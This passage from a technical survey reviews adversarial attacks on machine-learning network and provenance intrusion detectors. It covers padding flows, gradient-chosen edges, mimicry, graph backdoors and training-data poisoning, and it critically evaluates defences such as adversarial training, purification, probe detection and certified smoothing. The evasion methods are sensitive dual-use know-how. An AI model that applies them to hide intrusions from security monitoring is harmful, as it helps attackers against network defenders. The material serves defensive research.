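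A real neural network averages lists of numbers and learns how to use them, so the exact count will differ. The example still shows why the size of the disguise depends on how much malicious traffic the endpoint already carries.

### What a compromised host can change

In *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024) work out which changes an intruder can make to a flow graph by sending traffic. The table extends their reasoning to provenance graphs.

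| Change | Through network traffic | Through activity on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the malicious activity | Yes, by padding or delaying it | Yes, for example with other file names |
| New edges at the compromised host | Yes, with extra connections | Yes, if the malicious process also does ordinary things |
| New edges from other hosts | Only with forged source addresses, which many networks block | Only after compromising those hosts |
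| New nodes | Yes, by contacting new addresses or ports | Yes, by starting processes or creating files |
| Removed edges or nodes | No; this takes access to the flow exporter or graph builder | Only by tampering with the audit log |
| Corrupted training graph | Only if the detector retrains on live traffic | Only if the detector retrains on that host's activity |

An attacker can add edges with little effort, because a modern flow exporter can record a flow from a single packet. The original attack keeps working because the attacker does not change it.

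### One extra flow per endpoint

Venturi and colleagues tested E-GraphSAGE and a line-graph detector, LineGraphSAGE, on five botnets from the CTU-13 dataset and eight attack types from ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. They trained a separate classifier for each threat. On clean CTU-13 data, the average false negative rate (FNR) was 7% for E-GraphSAGE and 8% for LineGraphSAGE. On clean ToN-IoT data, it was 2% to 3% for both.

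They first raised the duration, byte counts and packet count of malicious flows. On CTU-13, the detection rate of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, fell to almost 10%, while the rates of the two graph detectors barely changed. The increments were the same for every flow and were chosen without knowledge of the graph detectors, so this result is weak evidence of how those detectors would handle changes calculated to evade them.

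Another attack left the malicious flows unchanged and added benign ones from each compromised node to random destinations. With one added flow per node, E-GraphSAGE missed most botnet traffic. LineGraphSAGE tolerated more added flows, but in most cases its detection rate fell below 50% after more than five per node. One likely reason is that in a line graph each flow is a node that keeps its own features and passes them on directly, whereas E-GraphSAGE uses them only in an average.

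Adding one ordinary flow per compromised node can add a lot of traffic relative to the malicious traffic, because each node is a single combination of address and port. It takes 13,755 extra flows to hide the Neris botnet's 20,284 malicious ones, and 201 to hide Menti's 204. A typical compromised node in Menti therefore has one malicious flow and one ordinary flow, so the ordinary flow contributes half of the node's average.

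The same arithmetic may explain why the method failed to hide one attack type, denial of service. The test set for that attack has 4,630 malicious flows but only 202 compromised nodes, or about 23 flows per node. Venturi and colleagues suggest that having so few nodes limits the attacker's influence, but the maximum of 20 added flows per node was also small compared with the number of malicious flows. With the scores from the earlier example, 23 suspicious and 20 ordinary flows average 0.53, just above the threshold. Testers should therefore report the ratio of added to malicious flows, and keep adding flows until that ratio is the same for every attack type.

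Two other attacks worked less well. Sending extra malicious flows to random hosts lowered detection at first, but for several threats detection rose again as the flows formed a recognisable pattern. Adding new nodes had little effect on E-GraphSAGE until there were about 100 of them with at least five flows each. Detection approached zero with 1,000 new nodes and 20 flows each, but those 20,000 extra flows are more than twice the number in the entire Menti test graph.

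The experiment also made the disguise easier than it would be in practice, because the team copied the features of real benign flows and gave the copies new endpoints. A random port on a random host might not answer, so a real attacker would often get a short, failed connection instead of the complete one used in the test.

### Choosing the edges with gradients

An attacker who knows the model can add the edges that best hide a malicious one. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Zhao and Hassan, 2026) tested this on Argus, Euler and VGRNN, which build a graph of hosts for each time window and score its edges. The attack uses the model's gradients to add innocuous-looking edges around the malicious one until the detector no longer flags it, and the added edges must also escape detection.

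The team tried to hide only edges that the detector had caught. In four of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset, the detector caught none, so the table shows the other eight. LANL contains real logins and traffic with a staged intrusion, OpTC simulates a company, and CI-2017 is a corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017.

| Detector | Dataset | Attack edges caught | Added edges per target that hid all of them |
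|---|---|---|---|
| Argus | LANL | 352 | 2 |
| VGRNN | LANL | 371 | 2 |
| VGRNN | CI-2017 | 3 | 2 |
| Euler | LANL | 407 | 5 |
| Euler | OpTC | 1,059 | 10 |
| Argus | OpTC | 1,053 | 20 |
| VGRNN | OpTC | Not given | Over 50; 50 hid 93.8% |
| Argus | CI-2017 | 145 | 50 hid none |

Two edges per target is very little traffic, but choosing them required full access to the model. An attacker working from a substitute model would probably need more edges, so these results show how little traffic evasion can take under favourable conditions. VGRNN's result on CI-2017 is based on three edges and provides almost no further evidence.

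Argus's resistance to evasion on CI-2017 is weak evidence of robustness, because it detected attacks poorly there even before the evasion attempt. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks attacks above benign edges, was close to zero. Scores that have little to do with whether an edge is malicious can be hard for an attacker to manipulate. The gradients used to guide the evasion may also have been uninformative. Testing Argus with an attack that does not use gradients would help to distinguish these two explanations.

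### Missed attacks or false alarms

In *REAL-IoT*, Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) converted three public datasets to a common format, merged them, and tested E-GraphSAGE, CAGN-GAT and Anomal-E. CAGN-GAT uses attention, which gives each neighbour a learned weight, and Anomal-E learns without labels. In these graphs a node is an IP address. The attacks perturbed the features with PGD, removed up to 30% of edges, and injected new nodes equal to up to 20% of the graph.

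The table shows the results at the largest PGD budget for each detector and at 20% injected nodes. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

| Detector | FNR: clean / PGD / new nodes | Precision: clean / PGD / new nodes |
|---|---|---|
| E-GraphSAGE | 17% / 9% / 16% | 0.94 / 0.65 / 0.80 |
| CAGN-GAT | 26% / 46% / 29% | 0.95 / 0.74 / 0.79 |
| Anomal-E | 90% / 0% / 90% | 0.91 / 0.21 / 0.40 |

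Zhan and colleagues conclude that PGD did the most damage. Accuracy fell sharply, but only CAGN-GAT missed many more attacks. PGD made Anomal-E flag almost everything, which no attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose. Adding nodes hid almost nothing from any of the three detectors, consistent with the weak effect Venturi and colleagues found for small numbers of nodes. The added nodes mainly caused false alarms, which could still wear out analysts.

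Removing edges had almost no effect on the detectors. A compromised host can't remove edges, so this result is more useful as evidence that the detectors tolerate lost records.

The team also built a small network of five Raspberry Pi computers, including one attacker, and recorded 4,161 flows. The attacks included a flood from forged addresses, which creates new nodes in real traffic. E-GraphSAGE and CAGN-GAT both missed about 4% of malicious flows. This is encouraging for detectors trained on other data, but floods and port scans are easy to spot, and the team did not try to hide them among ordinary connections.

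### Training with rewired flows

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, train E-GraphSAGE to expect added edges. The method has four steps:

1. Train the detector on the clean graph for 100 passes through the data.
2. Find the nodes with the fewest connections, those below the first percentile.
3. Copy some benign flows, keep their features and labels, and replace both endpoints of each copy with such nodes.
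4. Add the copies to the training graph and train for another 100 passes, increasing the number of copies every 20 passes.

The method probably works because many compromised ports carry only one malicious flow and therefore count as poorly connected nodes. Some copies then contain ordinary traffic next to a malicious flow that is still labelled "malicious", as in the attack.

The team again used CTU-13 and ToN-IoT, with up to 20 added flows per compromised node and up to 1,000 new nodes. Hardening worked best for Menti with added benign flows, raising the average detection rate from 2.7% to 92.6%. The gains were also large for Rbot, Murlo, distributed denial of service and password guessing. The other eight threats improved less, and no hardened classifier detected every attack.

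On clean data, the average F1 score rose slightly, from 0.959 to 0.962 on CTU-13 and from 0.994 to 0.995 on ToN-IoT. Despite the higher F1, the average precision and recall on CTU-13 imply that the FPR rose from about 0.19% to 0.25%, given that the test sets have ten benign flows for each malicious one. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would mean about 600 extra false alarms daily. For the Virut botnet, the implied FPR more than doubled.

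The attacks in the test closely resemble the training examples, since both give benign flows new endpoints at random. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for flows that still evaded detection. Running Zhao and Hassan's gradient-guided attack on the hardened detector would be a much tougher test. Meanwhile, the defence takes little enough work to be worth trying, at least where the defender already has labelled examples of the threats.

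### A language model as a filter

REAL-IoT tries to clean the graph before it reaches the detector. For each node, a program writes a summary of its connections. A language model reads the summary and returns a confidence score for whether the node is a victim of the attack, along with its reasoning. The program deletes the flagged nodes and all their edges, and the detector, CAGN-GAT, classifies what remains.

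The best results came from Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. On a graph of 100 original and 20 injected nodes, they raised CAGN-GAT's F1 score from a baseline of 0.720 to 0.815 and 0.770, respectively. With 1,000 original and 200 injected nodes, the gains were smaller, from 0.821 to 0.834 and 0.838. Other models lowered F1. On the small graph, DeepSeek R1 flagged one node correctly and 40 wrongly, and F1 fell to 0.608.

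These figures are poor evidence for the filter, mainly because the summaries given to the model label the synthetic edges. A defender on a live network has no such labels, and finding the attacker's edges is the hard part. A newer language model might use the labels better, but the test would be no more realistic.

Zhan and colleagues use the clean graph as the baseline and give no score for the attacked graph without the filter, so their results don't show how much damage the filter repaired. Repair alone can't raise the score above that baseline. Deleting nodes also changes which flows the detector has to classify, and Llama 4 Maverick deleted 35 of the 100 original nodes. A fair test would count every malicious flow on a deleted node as missed unless the filter raised an alert.

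Speed and price also matter. DeepSeek R1 took about 60 seconds per prompt, so processing a 1,200-node graph one node at a time would take about 20 hours. GPT-4o cost about $0.05 per call, or about $60 for the same graph.

### Mimicry on a host

On a host, an attacker can add ordinary activity instead of connections. For example, a malicious process might also read the configuration files and libraries that harmless programs read. Security researchers call this mimicry, and Wagner and Soto described it for host-based detectors in 2002.

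Goyal, Han, Wang and Bates showed in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023) that mimicry works against detectors that use provenance graphs. They inserted benign structures into the attack's graph so that malicious nodes had similar neighbourhoods to benign ones. Three early detectors, StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, were all highly vulnerable. ProvNinja, also from 2023, made the attack steps themselves less conspicuous. According to *Marlin* (2024), it does this with chains of "gadgets", sequences of common system actions that replace a rare one.

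In *MirGuard*, Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested newer detectors on CADETS, a provenance dataset from a US defence research exercise. One attack added edges between malicious and benign nodes while the detector was in use. Another altered nodes and edges in the training graph. The table gives F1 scores, and the percentages show how much of the graph the attack changed.

| Detector | Clean | In use, 10% | In use, 50% | Training, 10% | Training, 50% |
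|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatrace | 0.949 | 0.813 | 0.489 | 0.803 | 0.589 |
| MAGIC | 0.970 | 0.848 | 0.533 | 0.807 | 0.631 |
| FLASH | 0.972 | 0.837 | 0.657 | 0.808 | 0.522 |
| MirGuard | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.887 | 0.983 | 0.899 |

The detectors seem to have failed in different ways, judging by their false negative rates (FNR), which can be calculated from precision and F1. When the attack added edges at 10%, FLASH's FNR rose from almost zero to about 14%. MAGIC's FNR stayed near zero while its precision fell from 0.944 to 0.734, so the attack caused more false alarms but hid almost no malicious nodes. MAGIC's reported figures at 50% can't all be right, because a precision of 0.334 limits F1 to about 0.50 and the reported F1 is higher.

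The attacks were also very large. CADETS has 3.3 million edges and 1.6 million nodes, so changing 10% of either means altering about 330,000 edges or 160,000 nodes. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale changes are hard to make unnoticed. A test that changed 10 or 100 well-chosen edges around one malicious process would be closer to what an intruder would do.

MirGuard, the team's own detector, makes two altered copies of each training graph. It adds or removes nodes and edges and swaps features between nodes of the same type, but only where the result makes sense. For example, a process may write to a file, but a file can't connect to a network address. Training then pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of unrelated graphs apart, so that small alterations matter less. Finally, the detector groups the benign representations into clusters and scores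 a new node x by

score(x) = (distance from x to the nearest cluster centre) / (average such distance in training)

On clean data, MirGuard matched or beat the other detectors. Under the edge attack, its implied FNR was about 9% at every rate. This is a good result but, as with Galli's defence, the attacks were of the same kind as the alterations used in training.

Two other detectors have survived mimicry tests. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents CAPTAIN, which learns the settings of explicit rules and was unaffected by an attack that FLASH also partly withstood. *ProvAgent* (2026) ran the code that Goyal's team had released, again on CADETS, and found stable detection. ProvAgent learns what is normal for each kind of program, so adding behaviour that is unusual for a program makes it look more suspicious. That should defeat random padding. But the released code dates from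 2023 and was not designed to evade ProvAgent. An attacker who has taken over a browser could add only actions typical of browsers, and testers should try this.

Clean scores on provenance data also need some caution. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that detectors may rely on quirks in how a dataset was collected. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) found that five leading detectors performed poorly against real attacks in industrial data. An intruder has no reason to imitate normal activity if the detector already misses the attack. Shared frameworks such as *PIDSMaker* (2026) make it easier to compare detectors.

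### Longer context, weights and robust averages

One response to dilution is to give the detector more context, through longer time windows or more rounds of message passing. This can connect the steps of a slow attack, but it also brings in more ordinary activity. Suppose a host makes two ordinary flows a minute. In a six-minute window, its own traffic supplies the twelve flows from the earlier example. A window of two and a half hours contains 300, and the average falls to 0.11 without any effort by the attacker.

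Zhao and Hassan found that the effect of window length depends on the detector. On OpTC, the average precision of Argus fell from 0.760 with six-minute windows to 0.033 with 150-minute windows, while VGRNN did best with the longest windows. Long windows also delay alerts, because the detector has to wait for the window to close.

Choosing context that the attacker can't easily change may help more. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* mentions R-CAID, which ties each node's representation to its root cause, where the activity originated. An intruder can make a process read a hundred harmless files, but those reads don't change what started the process. The survey also lists KnowHow as robust to several mimicry attacks, but notes that in one study mimicry evaded every provenance detector evaluated.

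Weighting the edges multiplies the number of ordinary flows an attacker needs by a roughly fixed factor. If suspicious flows counted three times as much as ordinary ones, the attacker in the example would need 13 ordinary flows to get below the threshold instead of five. The detector also has to learn the weights, and an attacker can manipulate them like any other output. In REAL-IoT, the attention-based CAGN-GAT was no more robust to new nodes than E-GraphSAGE, which uses a plain average.

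Robust averages helped against poisoned baselines but can make detection worse here, because they discount unusual values, which in intrusion detection are often the attack. An attacker can easily add enough ordinary flows around a compromised host to outnumber the suspicious ones. With four suspicious flows at 0.9 and five ordinary flows at 0.1, the median is 0.1. If the same four were among 16 flows, a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom quarter would discard all four.

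The average of the four highest scores would stay at 0.9 however many ordinary flows the attacker added. But using this average would cause false alarms on busy machines. If one ordinary flow in 200 scores 0.9 by chance, a server with 1,000 flows will have about five such flows and set off the alert. A detector could use a higher threshold for busy machines, but an attacker could then raise a machine's threshold by making it look busy.

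There is little direct evidence on robust aggregation in intrusion detection. Galli and colleagues reject it for their purposes because it is slow and attackers can adapt to it, but they don't test it.

Detectors can also do without message passing. Zhao and Hassan built GIDS-Lite, which describes each edge by its two hosts and their history of contact, then scores it with PCA. It had the highest average precision on CI-2017 and OpTC, but VGRNN beat it on LANL and two detectors beat it on the fourth dataset, Campus. The gradient-guided attack doesn't apply to GIDS-Lite. Zhao and Hassan acknowledge that this doesn't prove it is robust, because the attacker can still influence the contact history. For example, if a laptop contacts a server every day for a week before the attack, the connection looks familiar.

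### Poisoned training graphs

Sang and colleagues provide some of the few published measurements of how poisoning the training graph affects an intrusion detector. With 10% of the graph altered, the implied false-negative rate was about 15% for MAGIC, 25% for FLASH and less than 1% for MirGuard. But the alterations damaged the graph generally and were not designed to hide a particular attack, and few intruders could alter that much of it.

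Research on graph learning in general has gone further. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) considers backdoors in which the attacker attaches small groups of nodes, called triggers, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a chosen label. An intruder on a network can rarely change labels, so *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) is more relevant. Its attack plants a backdoor without changing any label or any existing node or edge. The attacker knows part of the training data and works from a substitute model.

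Those limits are close to what a compromised laptop could manage at a company that retrains its detector every week. The laptop could contact the same few unusual addresses in the same pattern every week, and the detector might learn to treat that pattern as benign. It is an open question whether this works on flow or provenance graphs.

A tester can check for a backdoor by comparing a poisoned and a clean copy of the detector, as with other kinds of poisoning. Both copies judge the same malicious flows, first alone and then with the trigger pattern attached. The clean copy is needed because the pattern's extra connections dilute the neighbourhood even without a backdoor. If the false-negative rate rises from 5% to 60% in both copies, the cause is dilution, but if it rises to 60% only in the poisoned copy, the detector has learned the trigger. Capping each machine's share of the training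 data limits the drift of an average but may not prevent a backdoor, which may need only a few examples.

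## Choosing a defence against evasion

A defence against evasion has to work when the detector classifies a flow, because the attacker disguises each flow and leaves the training data alone. Capping each machine's share of that data therefore doesn't help. The simplest defence is to lower the alert threshold, which catches more disguised attacks but raises more false alarms. A more elaborate defence should catch more of these attacks than a lower threshold does at the same false-positive rate, but most of the experiments below don't include this comparison.

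### Training on disguised flows

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that keep the average loss J low on recorded flows. Adversarial training tries to keep the loss low on the worst version of each flow within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker's best alteration of the flows, and the outer minimum represents the defender's choice of θ. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training usually approximates it by running PGD on each batch of flows, then updates θ on the altered flows. With ten PGD steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as long as in ordinary training.

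Training a detector against small changes to every feature can make it weaker against one large change. The linear detector from the gradient tests has 76 weights of size 0.5, so a budget of 0.01 per feature could lower its margin by 0.38. Adversarial training tends to reduce the sum of the weights' sizes. Suppose it produces a detector that relies on ten features with weights of size 1. The same budget now lowers the margin by only 0.10. But stretching a two-second connection to a minute changes the scaled duration by 0.48. If duration is one of the ten features, this lowers the margin by 0.48, compared with 0.24 for the original detector.

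Training with a larger perturbation budget ε covers more attacks but eventually causes false alarms. If a benign flow lies within ε of a malicious one, the attacker can make the malicious flow identical to the benign one, and the detector can then catch it only by flagging the benign flow too.

In *Adversarial Training for Deep Learning-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Debicha, Dricot and colleagues (2021) ran an early test on NSL-KDD. Their network labelled 99.61% of the test records correctly. FGSM cut this to 14.13%, and BIM and PGD cut it to 8.85%. These methods must have altered benign records too, because 53% of the test records were benign and accuracy would otherwise have stayed above half. The lower accuracy figures therefore mix missed intrusions with false alarms that an intruder has no reason to cause.

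The team then retrained the network on mixtures in which PGD-altered records made up 30% to 90% of the data. This helped, and training on larger changes helped more, up to a point. The proportion of altered records mostly made no consistent difference. Accuracy on clean data fell slightly, and a strong enough attack still evaded detection.

Later work has tried changes closer to those an intruder can make. In 2025, Galli and colleagues applied adversarial training to graphs by rewiring flows, but their gains also came against attacks that resembled the training examples. A defender should therefore build the training examples from the threat model. For most detectors, this means altering only the malicious flows, recomputing the dependent features, and including long delays and heavy padding as well as small changes.

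### Keeping a policy steady

Adversarial training suits an RL detector because every training flow has a true label. But a response agent has no list of correct actions, and a false observation can affect a series of decisions. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which the attacker replaces the true state s with a false observation ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The agent acts on ŝ, but what happens next depends on s.

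The paper proves a limit on the damage. For an agent with policy π, the largest loss in expected total reward is at most

α · max D(π(s), π(ŝ)), where α = 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R

R is the size of the largest reward. D is the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities in the two cases. With only two actions, D is the change in the probability of either one.

For an RL detector with γ = 0.001 and rewards of +1 and −1, α is about 2. If a false observation flips the label, D is 1 and the loss is at most about 2, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. For a response agent with γ = 0.9, α is 182. Total rewards can differ by at most 20 here, so the limit on the loss is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 11 percentage points.

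This result suggests penalising the agent during training if a permitted false observation could change its choice. For a DQN, the penalty in each state is

max( max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c )

where a* is the action that the network prefers in the true state and c is a small positive number. For a flow that an RL detector labels malicious, the expression in square brackets is the margin with its sign reversed. In the earlier example, a budget of 0.01 could lower a margin of 0.36 to −0.02, so the penalty is 0.02. Training then raises the worst-case margin until it reaches c.

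The penalty protects whatever choice the network currently makes, even a wrong one. If an RL detector labels an attack benign, the penalty makes that mistake harder to change. Using the true label in place of a* would be better, and would make the method nearly the same as adversarial training.

The benefit over adversarial training is clearer for agents whose actions affect the next state. The table shows average rewards for two simulated robots, with and without the strongest of five attacks. The agent in the second row was attacked during half of its training steps.

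| Training method | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, attacked | Humanoid, no attack | Humanoid, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 5,271 | 884 |
| PPO with adversarial training | 174 | 42 | 234 | 98 |
| PPO with the penalty | 3,523 | 1,403 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Adversarial training left both robots barely able to move, even without an attack.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested their method on Atari games and simulated robots, which is only indirect evidence for network defence. A test on a response agent would need a different B(s), the set of observations an attacker can show the agent in state s, because a host's reported status is either right or wrong, while a robot's sensor reading can be slightly off. In Han and colleagues' 32-node network, if three nodes are compromised, an attacker has 3 × 29 = 87 ways to hide one of them and raise a false alarm about a healthy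 node. Training could check all 87 without using gradients.

The penalty also doesn't account for an attacker who plans several steps ahead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) addresses this by alternately training the agent and an attacker.

### Cleaning the input

Purification leaves the detector unchanged and tries to remove the attacker's changes from each flow. Merzouk did this with a diffusion model, a type of generative model that learns to remove noise from data. The method adds random noise to a flow's features, uses the model to remove it step by step, and passes the result to the detector. After t steps of adding noise, the flow x has become

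x_t = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · z

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows.

The number of steps matters a great deal. Suppose two kinds of flow differ by 0.5 in one scaled feature. With Merzouk's standard settings, they still differ by 0.49 after 44 steps, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. This noise masks an attacker's change of 0.03 but not the difference between the flows. After 600 steps, the flows differ by only 0.08 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.99. The model can still produce a plausible flow from this, but its output barely depends on the flow that arrived.

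The table shows accuracy on UNSW-NB15, where the attack was FGSM with ε = 0.03.

| Test data | Without purification | After 44 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 80% |
| Attacked | 2% | 78% |

Other attacks gave similar results. Accuracy after purification ranged from 74% for Carlini-Wagner to 81% for DeepFool, each at its best number of steps.

The loss of six percentage points of accuracy on clean data could be a serious drawback. About 45% of the test records are benign, so if all the new errors were false alarms, the FPR would rise by 13 points. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would mean 130,000 more false alarms. The new errors may instead be mostly missed attacks, but accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

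Merzouk concludes that the best amount of noise depends on the size of the attacker's change, ε, because the best noise variance was close to 0.03 when ε was 0.03. The match is probably a coincidence, because the best variance only doubled when ε rose fivefold, from 0.01 to 0.05. With a different noise schedule, which raised accuracy under attack to 81%, the best variance was only about 0.004.

Purification is also slow. Judging by the sizes of the two networks, its 44 steps of noise removal take nearly 300 times as much calculation as the classification. A company could reduce the amount of calculation by purifying only flows that score just below the alert threshold, but it would then miss attacks disguised well enough to score far below it.

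The attacks in these experiments targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who knew about the purifier could look for changes that survive it, so the 78% is probably too optimistic against such an attacker. Purification best suits a detector that the defender can't retrain, such as a vendor's product, provided the defender can access its input.

### Voting and spotting probes

Several different detectors can vote on each flow. If an attack independently evades each of three detectors 30% of the time, it evades a majority 22% of the time and all three only 3% of the time. Raising an alert whenever any detector flags the flow therefore protects much better than a majority vote, but it also raises every detector's false alarms. In practice the detectors' errors are correlated, because changes that evade one often evade another.

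In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested voting and two other defences in a framework called TIKI-TAKA. They trained three types of neural network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and attacked them with five methods that rely on the detector's verdicts. The attacks could change 22 features, mostly related to timing, by up to 20% each.

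The second defence, ensemble adversarial training, retrains the networks on flows altered by white-box attacks on all three. The third looks for attackers probing the detector. The table gives average success rates, estimated from the paper's charts, for the five attacks when the task was to separate malicious from benign traffic.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained | Retrained, with probe detection |
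|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three networks | 27% | 19% | 5% |
| The three networks voting | 11% | 12% | 5% |

The paper reports that voting gave an average benefit of 17.12 percentage points in this task and 9.02 points in naming the type of attack. Voting reduced the success rate to almost zero for nine of the 14 attack types, including botnet traffic. But after retraining, the voting detector had an implied false-positive rate of about 1.1%, higher than that of any of its three members. This suggests that voting favours raising an alert, which may account for some of its robustness.

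Retraining lowered the attacks' average success rate by 5.78 points in the first task and 6.70 in the second, with voting included in both averages. The paper's charts show that these figures are reductions, although its text presents them as the success rates that remained. In the first task, retraining helped the single networks but not the voting detector, against which one attack became twice as successful. In the second, it lowered the success of all five attacks on the voting detector by 1 to 7 points. Of the altered flows that had fooled a single network before retraining, 40% to 53% still fooled it in the first task, perhaps because the black-box attacks had made different changes from the white-box attacks used in training.

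Probe detection looks for the many similar flows that an attacker sends when searching by trial and error. For each IP address, the system stores up to 500 recent flows, each condensed into three numbers by a neural network. It blocks the address if a new flow is, on average, extremely close to its 200 nearest neighbours. Four of the five attacks triggered the block at the 201st query, the earliest possible, and the fifth triggered it within 208. Most of the attacks that still succeeded needed only one query, because the detector had already missed the original flow.

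An attacker can get around this defence in several ways. An attacker with five addresses can send nearly 1,000 queries before any address is blocked, and one with a private copy of the detector never has to query the live system. An agent like the one Domico and colleagues trained needs no feedback once it is in use. Mixing probes with unrelated traffic also helps the attacker. If probes make up 40% of the total, they can account for at most 200 of every 500 stored flows.

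The test produced no false alarms on traffic simulated from the training set, but a real host's traffic can be much more repetitive. A monitoring program that contacts the same server every minute produces 200 nearly identical flows in less than three and a half hours. The defender would need to exempt such programs, and an attacker could then imitate one.

### Certified smoothing

All the defences so far rest on attacks that happened to fail. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee for each flow. The detector classifies many copies of the flow, each with different random noise added to its features, and returns the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then no change shorter than

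radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the radius is 0.23.

The radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. If an attacker changes only one feature, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.23, or about 28 seconds if durations range from 0 to 120 seconds. It doesn't cover the connection stretched to a minute, which changes the duration by 0.48. If the attacker changes all 76 features equally, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.23 / √76 ≈ 0.03 in each.

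The guarantee also takes a lot of computing, because the detector can't try every noisy copy and has to estimate a lower limit for p from a sample. If 100 copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.15. With 1,000 copies, those figures rise to 0.993 and 0.25.

Adding the same amount of noise to every feature works poorly for traffic data. Suppose attacks differ from benign flows by 0.02 in feature A and by 0.5 in feature B. Noise of 0.1 would hide the difference in A, while noise of 0.005 would preserve it but give a radius of only 0.012 for both features. With noise of 0.005 on A and 0.2 on B, the guarantee would cover a change of 0.012 in A alone or 0.47 in B alone.

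*BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that learns a suitable shape and size of noise for each feature. It gave stronger guarantees than earlier methods on all three traffic analysers tested, including Kitsune, and cut the delay by 99% on average compared with methods that calculate the exact limit. *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) presents a method that also gives each feature its own radius and is designed to enlarge the guaranteed region.

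BARS summarises its guarantee as the average radius over all features. A buyer should ask for the individual radii, because a large radius for a feature that the attacker can't change raises the average without adding protection. The buyer should also ask how many malicious flows are both detected and certified, because a certificate only guarantees that the label will stay the same, so a missed attack can be certified as "benign".

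The main weakness is that real changes to traffic can easily be larger than the guarantee covers. If a connection's packets are all 300 bytes long, adding one 60-byte packet lowers the minimum packet length by 240 bytes. If 0 to 1,500 bytes is rescaled to 0 to 1, that is a change of 0.16, and other features change too. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that an attack of this type, NetMasquerade, kept a high success rate against BARS on eight datasets. On some of them, it succeeded more often than without the defence, probably because the noise made the detector less accurate.

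This result doesn't disprove BARS's guarantee, since the attack made changes the guarantee doesn't cover. The NetMasquerade paper suggests certifying detectors against changes to the traffic itself, such as a limited number of added packets. *CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues, addresses this problem for padding, delays and dummy packets. A guarantee stated in these terms would be much easier to compare with a threat model than one stated as a distance between rows of features.

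### Features that are costly to fake

An attacker can change some features of the traffic without hindering the attack, but others are hard to change without giving up some of its goal. The intruder at the accounting firm wants to copy 20 GB in 30 days, or about 667 MB a day. Splitting the transfer into thousands of flows, delaying packets or adding padding doesn't lower that daily total. If the laptop normally uploads 200 MB a day, a simple count of outgoing bytes per machine would reveal the theft. To stay under a limit of 300 MB a day, the intruder could add only 100 MB to the laptop's normal traffic, so the copying would take 200 days unless they compromised more machines.

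Totals work well because additions can only raise them. An attacker can lower an average packet size by adding small packets, but can't lower the total number of bytes that way. Records kept by other machines, such as a file server's own count of the files it sent, are also harder to fake. However, a daily total comes late and won't reveal an intruder who steals one small but valuable file.

Removing every feature that an attacker could change is a mistake, because the detector can then miss attacks that aren't disguised. TIKI-TAKA left out three features, including the flow duration, that its attacks might have affected. After retraining, its networks labelled 77% to 79% of undisguised infiltration flows as benign. When Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras restored one of the three features, the total time between packets in the backward direction, detection of infiltration rose above 97%, although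 an attacker might be able to fake that feature.

### Retraining as the attacker adapts

A defender can also accept that some evasions will succeed and try to learn from them quickly. In *Adapting Under Fire* (Rivas, Saika and colleagues, 2025), two reinforcement-learning agents take turns. The attacking agent learns to alter packets so that an XGBoost classifier labels them benign, and the defending agent then chooses how to update the classifier.

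The agent has four options: learning from a random sample of new packets, asking for labels on the packets the classifier is least sure of, mixing typical and uncertain samples, or using the labels the classifier is confident about. The agent earns 10 points if accuracy passes a set threshold. Otherwise it earns 50 times the gain in accuracy minus 10 times the share of the training data used. For example, an update that uses 2% of the data and raises accuracy by three percentage points, without passing the threshold, earns 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3 points.

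The paper's abstract reports a 30% gain in accuracy from two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each. The attacker then trained again, and each cell in the table gives the accuracy before and after the attack. The ACI-IoT figures, from a network of household devices, are balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight.

| Dataset | Attacker's algorithm | Original classifier | Updated classifier |
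|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2017 | SAC | 97.1% → 64.5% | 91.9% → 78.5% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | DDPG | 97.5% → 64.3% | 93.7% → 77.6% |
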